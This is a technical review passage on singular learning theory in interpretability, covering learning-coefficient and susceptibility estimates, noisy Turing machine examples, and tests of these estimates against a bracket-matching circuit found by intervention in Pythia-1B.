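### Susceptibilities and gradients

The changes to the reward model's data were large. The typical data weight moved by 0.56 from its starting value of 1, and 5.3% of the weights became negative. Wang and colleagues say that the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that they found empirically that this direction is useful at such a large step.

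That leaves open whether a simpler calculation would give much the same direction. The sampler used $n\beta = 300$ and a penalty of $\gamma = 50{,}000$, so the loss needs a curvature of about 167 in some direction before it confines the samples as tightly as the penalty does. In all flatter directions, the samples form a nearly round cloud around the trained weights. If two losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are close to straight lines across such a cloud, their covariance is roughly

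$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_1, \ell_2) \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\nabla\ell_1\cdot\nabla\ell_2.$$

The dot product of the gradients measures how much a small training step on one example lowers the loss on the other. To the extent that this approximation holds, the method gives more weight to pairs whose training steps reduce the loss on Hard. It should then work under gradient descent whether or not training resembles sampling from a posterior. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their weights with weights computed from gradients.

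Hitchcock and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a smaller experiment. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty sites, keeping only grids where a connected cluster of filled sites reaches from bottom to top. A parameter $h$ between 0.35 and 0.6 controls how densely the grids are filled. The transformer predicts the sites one at a time. At some sites, called critical sites, the next site has to be filled or no cluster can span the grid.

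The ordinary susceptibility to $h$ mostly reflected how far a grid's density was from the average in training. When Hitchcock and colleagues counted only the loss at critical sites, the susceptibility was positive at every density and largest for sparse grids. They inferred that sparse grids are the best data for learning to produce spanning clusters. New models learned this faster when trained on more sparse grids and more slowly when trained on more dense grids.

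Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient predicted this result as cleanly. The dot product between the gradient of the loss at each density and the gradient at critical sites came closer, with some of the same structure. So in this case the posterior samples gave a clearer signal than gradients at the trained weights, although the gradients already contained part of it. One can also guess the result without either calculation, because a sparse grid has fewer alternative routes from bottom to top and so is likely to have more critical sites. Hitchcock and colleagues didn't systematically test whether the susceptibilities depend on the sampler's settings.

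## Programs whose structure is known, 2024 to 2026

An LLC estimate or a susceptibility is useful for interpretability only if it reflects the network's internal structure, and nobody knows a language model's structure beforehand. A Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, is a fairer test. It moves along a tape one square at a time, following a table of instructions that shows its structure. Many different tables also produce the same answers, so researchers can check whether the geometry of the loss distinguishes machines that behave identically.

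### Machines that misread their instructions

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine has two states, reject and accept, and starts in reject on the first symbol. In the reject state, it moves right if it reads B and switches to accept without moving if it reads A. Its transition table has six rows, one for each combination of a symbol (A, B or blank) and a state. Each row gives a symbol to write, a next state and a direction to move.

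Tables are discrete, so they have no loss landscape. Murfet and Troiani create one by replacing each entry with a probability distribution. For example, a noisy machine that reads A in the reject state might switch to accept with probability 0.9 and stay in reject with probability 0.1. It samples again each time it uses the entry, so the same entry can give different results at different steps. Each of the table's six rows has two free probabilities for the symbol, one for the state and two for the direction, so noisy machines of this size form a space of 6 × 5 = 30 dimensions. Ordinary machines, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, are the corners of this space.

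Let $h_x(w)$ be the probability that the noisy machine $w$ gives the wrong answer on input $x$ after a fixed number of steps. The loss is

$$H(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_x(w)^2\big],$$

which is zero for every ordinary machine that answers all the inputs correctly. Near such a machine, the excess loss of the statistical model stays between two constant multiples of $H$, so both have the same learning coefficient. Any two correct machines have exactly equal loss on every dataset. That removes a doubt about the bracket experiment, where two networks could classify every example correctly and still differ in loss. With enough data, the posterior favours the neighbourhood of the correct machine with the lower $\lambda$, although Murfet and Troiani expect lower-order terms to matter as well.

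The curvature of this loss has a concrete meaning. Let $g_i(x)$ be the number of ways in which a single misreading of type $i$ makes the answer on $x$ wrong. At a correct machine,

$$\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\big].$$

Suppose the machine runs for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, and consider the instruction to switch to accept on reading A. A single misreading doesn't change the result on A, AB or AA, because the machine stays on the A and applies the instruction again. On BA, it reaches the A only at the second step, so it has no step left to correct the error. So $g$ is 1 for BA and 0 for the other inputs, and if all six are equally likely, the loss along this direction has leading term $w^2/6$.

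Six inputs allow at most six independent directions of curvature, so some degeneracy is inevitable. For 24 of the 30 directions, no single misreading changes any answer, which is a more informative result. The other six concern the instructions a programmer would pick out as essential: the next state in the four rows that the machine uses, and which way it moves after a B.

### Robust programs and the Hessian

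If a machine gives the right answers despite any $C$ misreadings, a wrong answer takes at least $C + 1$. The probability of error is then of order $C + 1$ in the noise, and the loss is of order $2(C+1)$. For a machine with $d$ noisy directions, Murfet and Troiani derive

$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

If only the 24 harmless directions can vary, then $C = 1$ and $\lambda$ is at most 6, compared with 12 for a regular model of that size. Murfet had discussed this link between error correction and higher-order degeneracy in a 2024 post, *Simple versus Short*. A longer program can have a lower $\lambda$ than a shorter one because instructions for recovering from errors add length but can make the loss flatter.

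*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of this flatness. A machine reads strings of one to $T$ As and should accept all of them. It starts in the reject state and switches to accept when it reads an A. It can misread only this instruction, with probability $w$. It runs for exactly $T$ steps, reading blanks after the string ends, and a blank always sends it to accept.

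Take $T = 3$ and make the three inputs equally likely. After A or AA the machine reads at least one blank, so it always accepts. It rejects AAA only if it misreads the instruction three times in a row, which has probability $w^3$. The loss is therefore

$$H(w) = \tfrac13 w^6.$$

Its second derivative at $w = 0$ is zero, so the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, does not show that this instruction matters. The Fisher information, which one test on a language model uses to measure curvature, is also zero there. The learning coefficient is 1/6, which equals the bound for $d = 1$ and $C = 2$.

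Susceptibilities, which measure how a posterior average responds to a change in the data, do detect the instruction. With one noisy direction, the quantity to average is $H$ itself. The squared error on A or AA is zero, so it differs from the average loss by $-H$. The squared error on AAA is $w^6$, or $3H$, so it differs by $2H$. The susceptibilities are minus the covariances of these differences with $H$:

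$$\chi_{\mathrm{A}} = \chi_{\mathrm{AA}} = \mathrm{Var}(H), \qquad \chi_{\mathrm{AAA}} = -2\,\mathrm{Var}(H).$$

Under a posterior proportional to $e^{-\beta H}$ with a uniform prior, $\mathrm{Var}(H)$ is about $\lambda/\beta^2$. With $\beta = 100$, the values are about 0.000017 for A and AA and −0.000033 for AAA. The negative value correctly identifies AAA as the input that depends on the instruction. The positive values are again ambiguous. In this case, the instruction has no effect on A and AA.

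Snikkers and colleagues then let the machine write wrong symbols as well. The machine never returns to a square it has left, so these errors can't affect the answer. The Hessian is zero in these directions too, but here the susceptibility is zero for every input. Susceptibilities can therefore distinguish a direction where the loss rises very slowly from one where it doesn't rise at all. The learning coefficient also distinguishes them, since the misread instruction contributes 1/6 and the wrong symbols contribute nothing. However, it doesn't identify which input exposes the fault.

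A plain ablation would find the same dependence, because setting $w$ to 1 makes the machine reject AAA and still accept A and AA. The example therefore shows the limits of curvature more than a unique advantage of susceptibilities. The result also depends on sampling far from the trained setting. At $w = 0.1$ the loss is only about 0.0000003, and with $\beta = 100$ the posterior spreads over values of $w$ up to about 0.6. A sampler kept much closer to the trained setting would measure almost no response.

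### Learning coefficients and program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that performs it. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, used this length to bound the learning coefficient. A short program tends to have a low coefficient because it leaves most of a large table unused, and the unused entries are flat directions. But a program with a low coefficient isn't necessarily short, as error-correcting programs show.

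*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects $\lambda$ to program length in another way. The Solomonoff distribution $M(z)$ is the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with the string $z$ when its program is random bits. A particular program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$, so strings with short programs are more probable, and $-\log M(z)$ acts as an ideal code length.

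Some of these programs carry out Bayesian learning. Troiani and Murfet construct one that uses random bits to choose a small cell of a model's parameter space, generates an example from the centre of the cell, and keeps choosing smaller cells inside it as the output grows. The cells shrink fast enough that example number $t$ adds an error of at most $1/t^2$ to the logarithm of the probability. These errors sum to at most $\pi^2/6$, so the program produces any dataset with a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian evidence. Since this is only one of the programs that contribute to $M$, the ideal code length for a dataset $z$ of $n$ examples can exceed the model's free energy $F_n$ by at most a constant:

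$$-\log M(z) \le F_n + C.$$

When Watanabe's theorem applies, $\lambda\log n$ is therefore the main term in this bound that grows with $n$, apart from the data term. The constant $C$ includes the length of the program that describes the model, which can easily outweigh $\lambda$. Suppose two models have equal loss, but one takes 20,000 bits to describe and has $\lambda = 10$, while the other takes 5,000 bits and has $\lambda = 500$. For a million examples, ignoring the smaller terms, the first model's bound exceeds the data term by about 20,200 bits and the second's by about 15,000. The model with the lower $\lambda$ gives the shorter code only above about 1.6 billion examples.

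The bound can also be far from the true value of $-\log M$. If a program of $\ell$ bits generates data from the true distribution, as with the Turing machines above, $M$ gives every dataset at least $2^{-\ell}$ times its true probability. The extra code length is then at most $\ell$ bits for any number of examples. The $\lambda\log n$ term comes from not knowing which setting of a given model is right, and it can keep growing after the length of the shortest program has become negligible.

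### Different algorithms with the same answers

For their main experiment, Snikkers and colleagues needed a task that many machines solve in different ways. Each input contains only As and Bs or only 0s and 1s, and the machine should accept inputs that contain an A or a 0. The machines are finite automata, which read the input once from left to right and write nothing, so they differ only in their state transitions. Each has a start state, an accept state, a reject state and two spare states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Once a machine enters the accept or reject state, it stays there.

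A machine with five symbols and three states that it can leave has a table of 15 entries, each containing one of five next states. Of the roughly 30.5 billion possible tables, 18,980,499 give the right answer within five steps on all 28 strings of up to three symbols. Many of these differ only in entries that the machine never uses. Setting the unused entries to a standard value leaves 38,019 distinct machines.

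A machine is path-separable if its states, apart from the start state, can be split into two groups, one visited only by accepted strings and the other only by rejected strings. In one of the paper's examples, accepted strings pass through $s_1$ and never $s_2$, while rejected strings do the opposite. In another, the accepted string BBA passes through both. Both machines give the same 28 answers, but only the first machine's answer is fixed once it leaves the start state.

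The susceptibility matrix has a row for each string and a column for each table entry. Snikkers and colleagues proved that in a path-separable machine, the block with rows for accepted strings and columns for reject-side entries has rank at most 2, meaning that all its columns are linear combinations of the same two columns. The same holds for the block with rows for rejected strings and columns for accept-side entries.

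The proof is short. Let $\phi_C$ be the loss when only entry $C$ varies, with every other entry at its correct value. If the machine never consults $C$ on input $x$, then varying $C$ alone can't cause an error on $x$, so the product $\phi_C h_x^2$ is zero. The covariance formula then reduces to

$$\chi_x^C = \langle\phi_C\rangle\langle h_x^2\rangle + \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, H).$$

Within a column, $\langle\phi_C\rangle$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, H)$ are constant, so every column is a multiple of the list of values $\langle h_x^2\rangle$ plus a multiple of a list of ones.

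Their other theorem applies to machines whose table stays the same when A is exchanged with 0 and B with 1, with or without an exchange of $s_1$ and $s_2$. If the input distribution, the prior and the simulation of the noisy machine also respect the exchange, the machine's matrix is unchanged when its rows and columns are reordered to match. For example, if the exchange leaves the states alone, the value for the string AB and the entry for A in the start state equals the value for the string 01 and the entry for 0 in the start state.

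The rank theorem shows that path separation implies low rank, but it doesn't establish the converse. Snikkers and colleagues found that both held in their estimates for all 38,019 machines. A machine was path-separable exactly when some division of its states gave both blocks a rank of at most 2. Sampling noise can raise the rank of an estimated matrix, but it is unlikely to explain this result because the third singular value, which would be zero at rank 2, was typically about half the largest in the blocks that exceeded the bound.

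The observed rule identifies which of these machines are path-separable, but low rank doesn't always show how to divide their states. One of the paper's examples has blocks of rank 1 and 2 when $s_1$ is on the accept side and $s_2$ is on the reject side, but some of its runs visit the wrong side with that division. The machine is path-separable only if both spare states go on the accept side.

When Snikkers and colleagues plotted the matrices in two dimensions with UMAP, the path-separable machines formed a large cluster of their own. The first principal component correlated at −0.97 with how often runs visit the wrong side and at 0.84 with how long a machine takes to reach its answer, so it alone can't distinguish the two properties. In the plane of the next two components, exchanging the symbols in a machine's table moved its point close to the mirror image of its original position. The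 median distance from the exact mirror image was 0.06, compared with 1.42 between random pairs of machines. This pattern doesn't depend on meeting the symmetry theorem's conditions exactly, since the simulation behind the plot doesn't meet them.

These results support the idea that responses to data can reflect an algorithm's structure, but they provide less support for Watanabe's theory as the explanation. The rank proof doesn't use a learning coefficient or require a large number of examples. It holds for any distribution over noisy machines for which the averages exist, because it depends only on which entries each string uses. Varying one entry at a time and recording the error on each string would be a simpler way to show the separation, which would appear as blocks of zeros.

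### What carries over to trained networks

The algebra of the rank theorem also applies to a neural network. If varying any single attention head in a group had no effect on the loss for a group of tokens, the block of susceptibilities for those heads and tokens would have rank at most 2. But a head usually has at least a small effect on most tokens, so a real block could at best be approximately low-rank. Low rank would also be weak evidence of separate paths, because in the small language model that Baker and colleagues studied, the whole matrix for each layer was close to low-rank. One principal component explained nearly all of its variance.

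Someone interpreting a language model would also have to find the right groups. The automata have only four possible divisions into an accept side and a reject side, and their inputs can be divided by correct answer. Sixteen attention heads can be divided between two sides in 65,536 ways, and predicting text offers no equally obvious way to divide the tokens. Attention heads are also less clearly defined than table entries. A table entry has one stated function, such as choosing the next state after an A, while a head may do several things, and a mechanism may not fit within one head.

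Another difference is that the noisy machine can recover from a misreading, because it draws again the next time it consults the same entry. A change to a network's weight affects every use of that weight in the same way, so repeated use gives no such protection. Duplicating a unit doesn't necessarily help either. In the tanh network with two units that each supply half the output, a change in one unit's output passes straight into the sum. A network could still correct errors, for example if a later layer ignored small disagreements between several copies, but the bound for Turing machines doesn't show that trained networks do this.

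Murfet and Troiani point out that the geometry assigned to a program depends on the machine that simulates it, how errors enter the simulation and the time limit. In a neural network, the architecture and the data already determine the loss, so researchers don't have to choose an encoding. But without a chosen encoding, nobody has a mapping from regions of weights to programs.

Murfet and Troiani also acknowledge that no general formal definition of a program's internal structure exists, so they build their case from examples. For path separation and symmetry, Snikkers and colleagues chose a structure and then worked out its effect on the susceptibilities. Interpreting a network requires inferring the structure from the susceptibilities. They came closest to this with the finer clusters in the UMAP plot, which they explained by trial and error, looking for rules in the tables that matched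 the clusters. One such rule was whether a machine stays in the start state when it reads B or 1. A trained network has no such table, so an interpreter who found similar clusters would have to intervene on the network to learn what distinguishes them.

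## Testing the geometry against circuits found by intervention

Snikkers and colleagues could check their susceptibilities against the automata's transition tables, but researchers working on large language models had no comparable reference. They compared their measurements with compression, sparse autoencoder features and benchmark scores, without first identifying a circuit by intervention. Their results therefore couldn't show whether the geometry identifies the components responsible for the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues had better evidence, but only from a small transformer.

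### Twenty runs of the toy model

In a forum post, one researcher tested whether the LLC estimate tracks the formation of structure in the toy model of superposition, where Chen and colleagues had seen the estimate rise as the loss fell. The test was whether the estimate would detect a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in the weight matrix's effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions the network uses.

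Of 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, about a quarter showed a plateau followed by a clean jump, and about one in five got stuck in a poor solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the LLC estimate was consistently higher midway through the jump than at random points in the same run. But the network's features had already emerged by about step 700, long before the jump, so the estimate responded to the change in rank rather than to the features forming.

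The researcher then varied the sparsity, which is how often each input is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps exactly two features and has no superposition, so no jump occurs. Yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much during training as at a sparsity of 0.7. The researcher concluded that drift in the LLC isn't a reliable sign of circuit formation.

The variation between seeds is a useful warning, but the sparsity result is weaker evidence than it appears. A network that learns to keep two features and drop the rest has formed some structure, so a large drift isn't necessarily a false alarm. Changing the sparsity also changes the data and the size of the loss, so the two drifts are hard to compare. The positive result comes from only about five runs, and a network in the middle of a jump isn't at a minimum, so its LLC isn't defined. The test also didn't use ablation,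 and a jump in rank is only a rough proxy for a circuit.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied a much larger network, Pythia-1B, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first identified a circuit by intervention alone and then compared it with the geometry at all 154 released checkpoints.

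The task is to close nested brackets of four types. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so a program can solve the task with a stack, a list that adds an item at each opening bracket and removes the latest item at each closing one. The stack's contents are known at every position, so the interventions have exact targets.

Pythia-1B has learned the task only partly. When a closing bracket comes next, it predicts the right one 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. If only the four closing brackets are compared, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

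The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each component, then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one. They used further tests to assign roles to 26 components.

| Step | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 |
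| Update the stack | The MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the type of bracket needed | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Choose the matching closing bracket | The MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

They found 24 directions in the model's internal vectors that encode the contents of the stack. Removing these from the components that update the stack lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

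This is strong evidence for the circuit, but the account is incomplete. Keeping only the named directions preserved about 76% of the model's preference for the correct bracket. Roles also changed during training. In a version with two bracket types, one head in layer 7 helped at step 1,000 but hurt at step 32,000. The comparison with geometry uses the same list of 26 components throughout.

### Measuring only where predictions survive

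To measure the geometry, Ji and colleagues defined loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They moved one component's weights at a time, scaling each change to the typical weight size in its matrix. They kept a sample only if the divergence stayed below 0.02, the ordinary loss changed by at most 0.1 and accuracy changed by at most two percentage points.

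They also computed the eigenvalues of each component's Fisher matrix, which give the LLC estimate through the earlier formula for a quadratic loss. They write the inverse temperature as $\tau$ instead of $n\beta$, and use $1/r^2$ instead of $\gamma$, where $r$ is the typical size of a move. When $\tau r^2$ is small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues, called the Fisher trace. When $\tau r^2$ is large, it counts the constrained directions, which are those with eigenvalues well above $1/\tau r^2$. Ji and colleagues call this count the large-temperature estimate, although $\tau$ is an inverse temperature.

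The trace can grow while the count barely changes. At $\tau r^2 = 10^6$, for example, a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 adds almost exactly $1/2$ to the count. If training doubles that eigenvalue, the direction's contribution to the trace also doubles, but the count hardly changes.

### Changes during training

The main test is whether a component's geometry changes at the same time as its causal effect, measured by ablation as the divergence in predictions when the component's output is set to zero. Ji and colleagues took the changes in both between neighbouring checkpoints, removed the part predictable from the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and computed rank correlations between the remainders. They chose their settings on six checkpoints and computed the statistics on the other 148. The table gives median correlations. The "typical effect" column pairs each component's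 geometry with the median ablation effect across all components instead of its own.

| Measure | Own effect, all 144 | Typical effect | Own effect, 26 in circuit | Own effect, other 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The correlation for the Fisher trace was positive in 97% of components, and this result replicated on a new set of bracket strings. But a component's trace followed the typical effect across components almost as closely as it followed that component's own effect. The trace can therefore indicate reasonably well when components in general gain or lose importance, but it is poor at identifying which ones do.

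A component's trace can also change because of weights elsewhere in the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints to see which weights were responsible. Late in training the trace rose, essentially all because of changes in the layers before the component. Changes in the component's own weights would on balance have lowered it. An interpreter who saw a head's refined LLC rise at such settings therefore couldn't conclude that the head itself had learned something.

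The count of constrained directions is much more specific to each component, but it barely correlates with the growth of the circuit's components. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that these components grow by acting more strongly along directions that already matter. Changes in the roles of the 26 components could also have weakened the correlation.

The learning coefficient also doesn't measure how much a model's predictions change when a parameter is set to zero. Suppose a model's output is $s\theta$ plus noise of variance 1, and training has set $\theta = 1$. The coefficient is $1/2$ for any non-zero $s$. Setting $\theta$ to zero changes the predictions by a KL divergence of $s^2/2$, which is 0.005 when $s = 0.1$ and 50 when $s = 10$. The correlation of 0.09 is therefore consistent with Watanabe's theory, but it is evidence against using the LLC to track a mechanism's growth.

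The gain Fisher does best by far. It measures the curvature of the loss when a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down. Zero-ablation scales that same output to zero, so the near-perfect correlation mostly shows that the effect of a small ablation predicts the effect of a full one. When Ji and colleagues also controlled for the gain Fisher, the trace's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.07. A researcher could therefore get almost all of this information by scaling each component's output down slightly, without exploring the space of weights.

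### The final checkpoint and natural text

At the end of training, LLC estimates ranked the 144 components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads. For closing brackets in natural text, the overall correlation fell to 0.16, and the correlation among the heads was slightly negative.

Ji and colleagues hadn't identified a circuit on natural text, and they scored only 177 brackets there, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings. Removing the stack directions lowered accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%, so some of the mechanism carries over. Shrinking each output by just 1% gave a correlation of 0.19, so the weak agreement isn't a result of ablation being too drastic.

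The choice of coordinates strongly affects these correlations. When the team let every weight move by the same absolute amount, rather than in proportion to the weights in its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. Changing the coordinates also changed the overall size of the moves. The true LLC doesn't depend on the coordinates, but nobody knows which ones an interpreter should use for a finite estimate.

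### Components that back each other up

Ablating components or measuring their geometry one at a time can miss a role they share. Ji and colleagues give the example $f(a,b) = a + b - ab$ at $a = b = 1$. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. If $u$ and $v$ are the distances of $a$ and $b$ from 1, the squared error is $u^2v^2$. The learning coefficient is zero when only one parameter varies, but when both vary it is $\lambda = 1/2$, with multiplicity $m = 2$.

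The eight heads in layer 0 were redundant in this way for part of training. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating each head separately added up to 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33, so most of the redundancy had gone.

The LLC estimates don't reflect this. The estimate for all eight heads together was about 2% below the sum of the separate estimates at step 32,000 and about 6% below it at the end. In the example, the joint coefficient is larger than the sum, whereas curvature alone can only make the joint estimate equal to the sum or smaller. The gap was smaller when the heads were more redundant, so it wouldn't have helped an interpreter find the backup.

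### Chains that leave the region

Ji and colleagues drew their own samples with other methods, but they also tested SGLD. They used Timaeus's reference software library at its standard settings of $\gamma = 100$ and $n\beta = 636$. They tested five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains for each.

None of the 48 chains ended in the region where predictions are preserved. At the smaller of two step sizes, $10^{-5}$, the typical weight had moved by about three times its own size. Most of that movement is noise, which over 160 steps moves each weight by about $\sqrt{160 \times 10^{-5}} = 0.04$. The penalty would permit a spread of 0.1.

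At least 21 of the 24 LLC estimates were also negative, because the chains reached weights with lower bracket loss than the checkpoint. This is partly because Pythia-1B was trained on general text and isn't at a minimum of the bracket loss. Using ordinary training text might give fewer negative estimates, but the weights would move about as far, since the noise doesn't depend on the data.

A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem. $\gamma$ has to be around 700,000 to hold a chain inside the region. At that strength, the loss barely affects where the chain goes, so the samples reflect the penalty instead of the network. Ji and colleagues conclude that researchers have to constrain the samples to the region directly.

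The finding makes earlier estimates for large models harder to interpret. The estimates by Urdshals and colleagues for the Pythia models imply a large rise in loss, so their chains probably left the region too. Chains in the two-layer transformers didn't necessarily leave it, because the samplers had other settings and the weights may differ in size.

Chains outside the region can still produce a useful statistic. Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint with a far weaker penalty. For the full model at the end of training, this raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6, about what the model would get by guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens. Over the course of training, the components' responses still tracked how well the model represented the distance to the latest open bracket, with a median correlation of 0.46 after the usual controls. None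 of the measurements inside the region tracked this. The correlation nearly vanished for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the responses followed the slow trend but not its timing. Such a statistic isn't an estimate of the LLC, so it needs its own justification.

### Curvature and higher-order degeneracy

The case for the LLC over older measures of flatness is that it detects degeneracy that curvature misses. Inside the preserved region, Ji and colleagues could test how much the estimate owes to anything beyond curvature. For random moves of typical size $r$, the average rise in loss is

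$$r^2A + r^4B + \dots,$$

where $A$ is half the Fisher trace and $B$ collects the quartic terms. The odd powers cancel because a move and its opposite are equally likely.

At $r = 0.0125$ and $\tau r^2 = 10^4$, the quartic correction was 0.032% of the estimate in the median case and below 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. This share grew with the size of the moves, reaching 9.5% at $r = 0.4$ for the settings that passed the team's checks. At that size, however, all samples stayed inside the region for only 18% of the component–checkpoint pairs measured.

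In this model, then, an LLC estimate measures curvature when its sampler stays where predictions are preserved. At the final checkpoint, the estimate ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997, so someone who can compute the Fisher matrix gains very little from the sampler.

A tiny quartic correction at a finite tolerance does not rule out higher-order degeneracy in Pythia-1B. Suppose a component has one direction with loss $\tfrac12w^2$ and 1,000 directions with loss $10^{-6}w^4$. At the setting above, the quartic directions make up about 1% of the estimate. In the limit of zero tolerance, each quartic direction contributes $1/4$ to the learning coefficient, so together they make up 250 of a total of 250.5.

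The count of constrained directions does not suggest that the limit is near. For a typical head at the final checkpoint, the count is roughly 2,000 at $\tau r^2 = 10^6$, far below the maximum of about a million for a head of that size. Most directions hardly matter at that resolution, as singular learning theory would suggest, although the Fisher matrix is enough to show this. But the count quadruples with each tenfold increase in $\tau r^2$ up to that point and grows even faster beyond it, so there is no plateau to report as the head's learning coefficient.

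The paper's main theorem doesn't help with higher-order degeneracy either. It assumes that the number of independent ways a component's weights can change the predictions is the same at all nearby weights. The component's learning coefficient is then half that number. This assumption rules out quartic directions, but freezing the other weights can create them. For example, the loss $(y + x^2)^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2$, but with $y$ fixed at zero it becomes $x^4$, which has $\lambda = 1/4$. The Turing machine whose Hessian misses an essential instruction shows that such cases can matter for mechanism. The Pythia test shows only that they contribute almost nothing to the estimate at workable settings.

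Some information beyond curvature was weakly related to the circuit. Ji and colleagues measured how scaling one component's output changes the model's response to another. For pairs in the circuit, this measure correlated with the interaction when both components were ablated, at 0.14 to 0.16 on three fresh sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. The learning coefficient doesn't necessarily contain this information. In a small model from the same paper, a number $\kappa$ sets how strongly two components interact. The interaction under joint ablation is 0 when $\kappa = 0$ and 1.33 when $\kappa = 2$, but the Fisher matrix and the learning coefficient are the same for both values.

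### One network and a small group of researchers

The Pythia-1B result is a correlation across 154 checkpoints of one training run, for one circuit, so it can't show whether geometry follows differences between runs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) shows how much runs might differ by following a circuit for grammatical agreement in ten copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. In six of them, a different attention head became the most important during training. The role moved from a later layer towards the middle in three of those six, and to a later layer in two. In one copy, the mechanism was disrupted late in training with no loss of the behaviour.

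The favourable evidence is similarly limited, because most of it comes from one network of collaborators. Ji and colleagues cite nine earlier papers that estimate LLCs or susceptibilities in trained networks, and Murfet is an author of all nine. In 2026 he, Hoogland and two others from Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution, a nonprofit. It hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million, and singular learning theory is one of its research bets.

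These studies share software, tuning habits and judgements about which runs look sound, so one mistake could affect many of them. That doesn't make the results wrong. The same people have published their own failed predictions, and Hoogland co-wrote the benchmark that exposed problems with plain SGLD.

Tests by other researchers have been less favourable. Lakkapragada got inconclusive results when he tested the role of free energy, and the forum study's results were mostly negative. Modular addition comes closest to a repeated success. In both the 2023 experiment and the work of Cullen and colleagues, LLC estimates reflected the difference between memorising and generalising. Neither study compared the LLC of individual components with the effect of ablating them.
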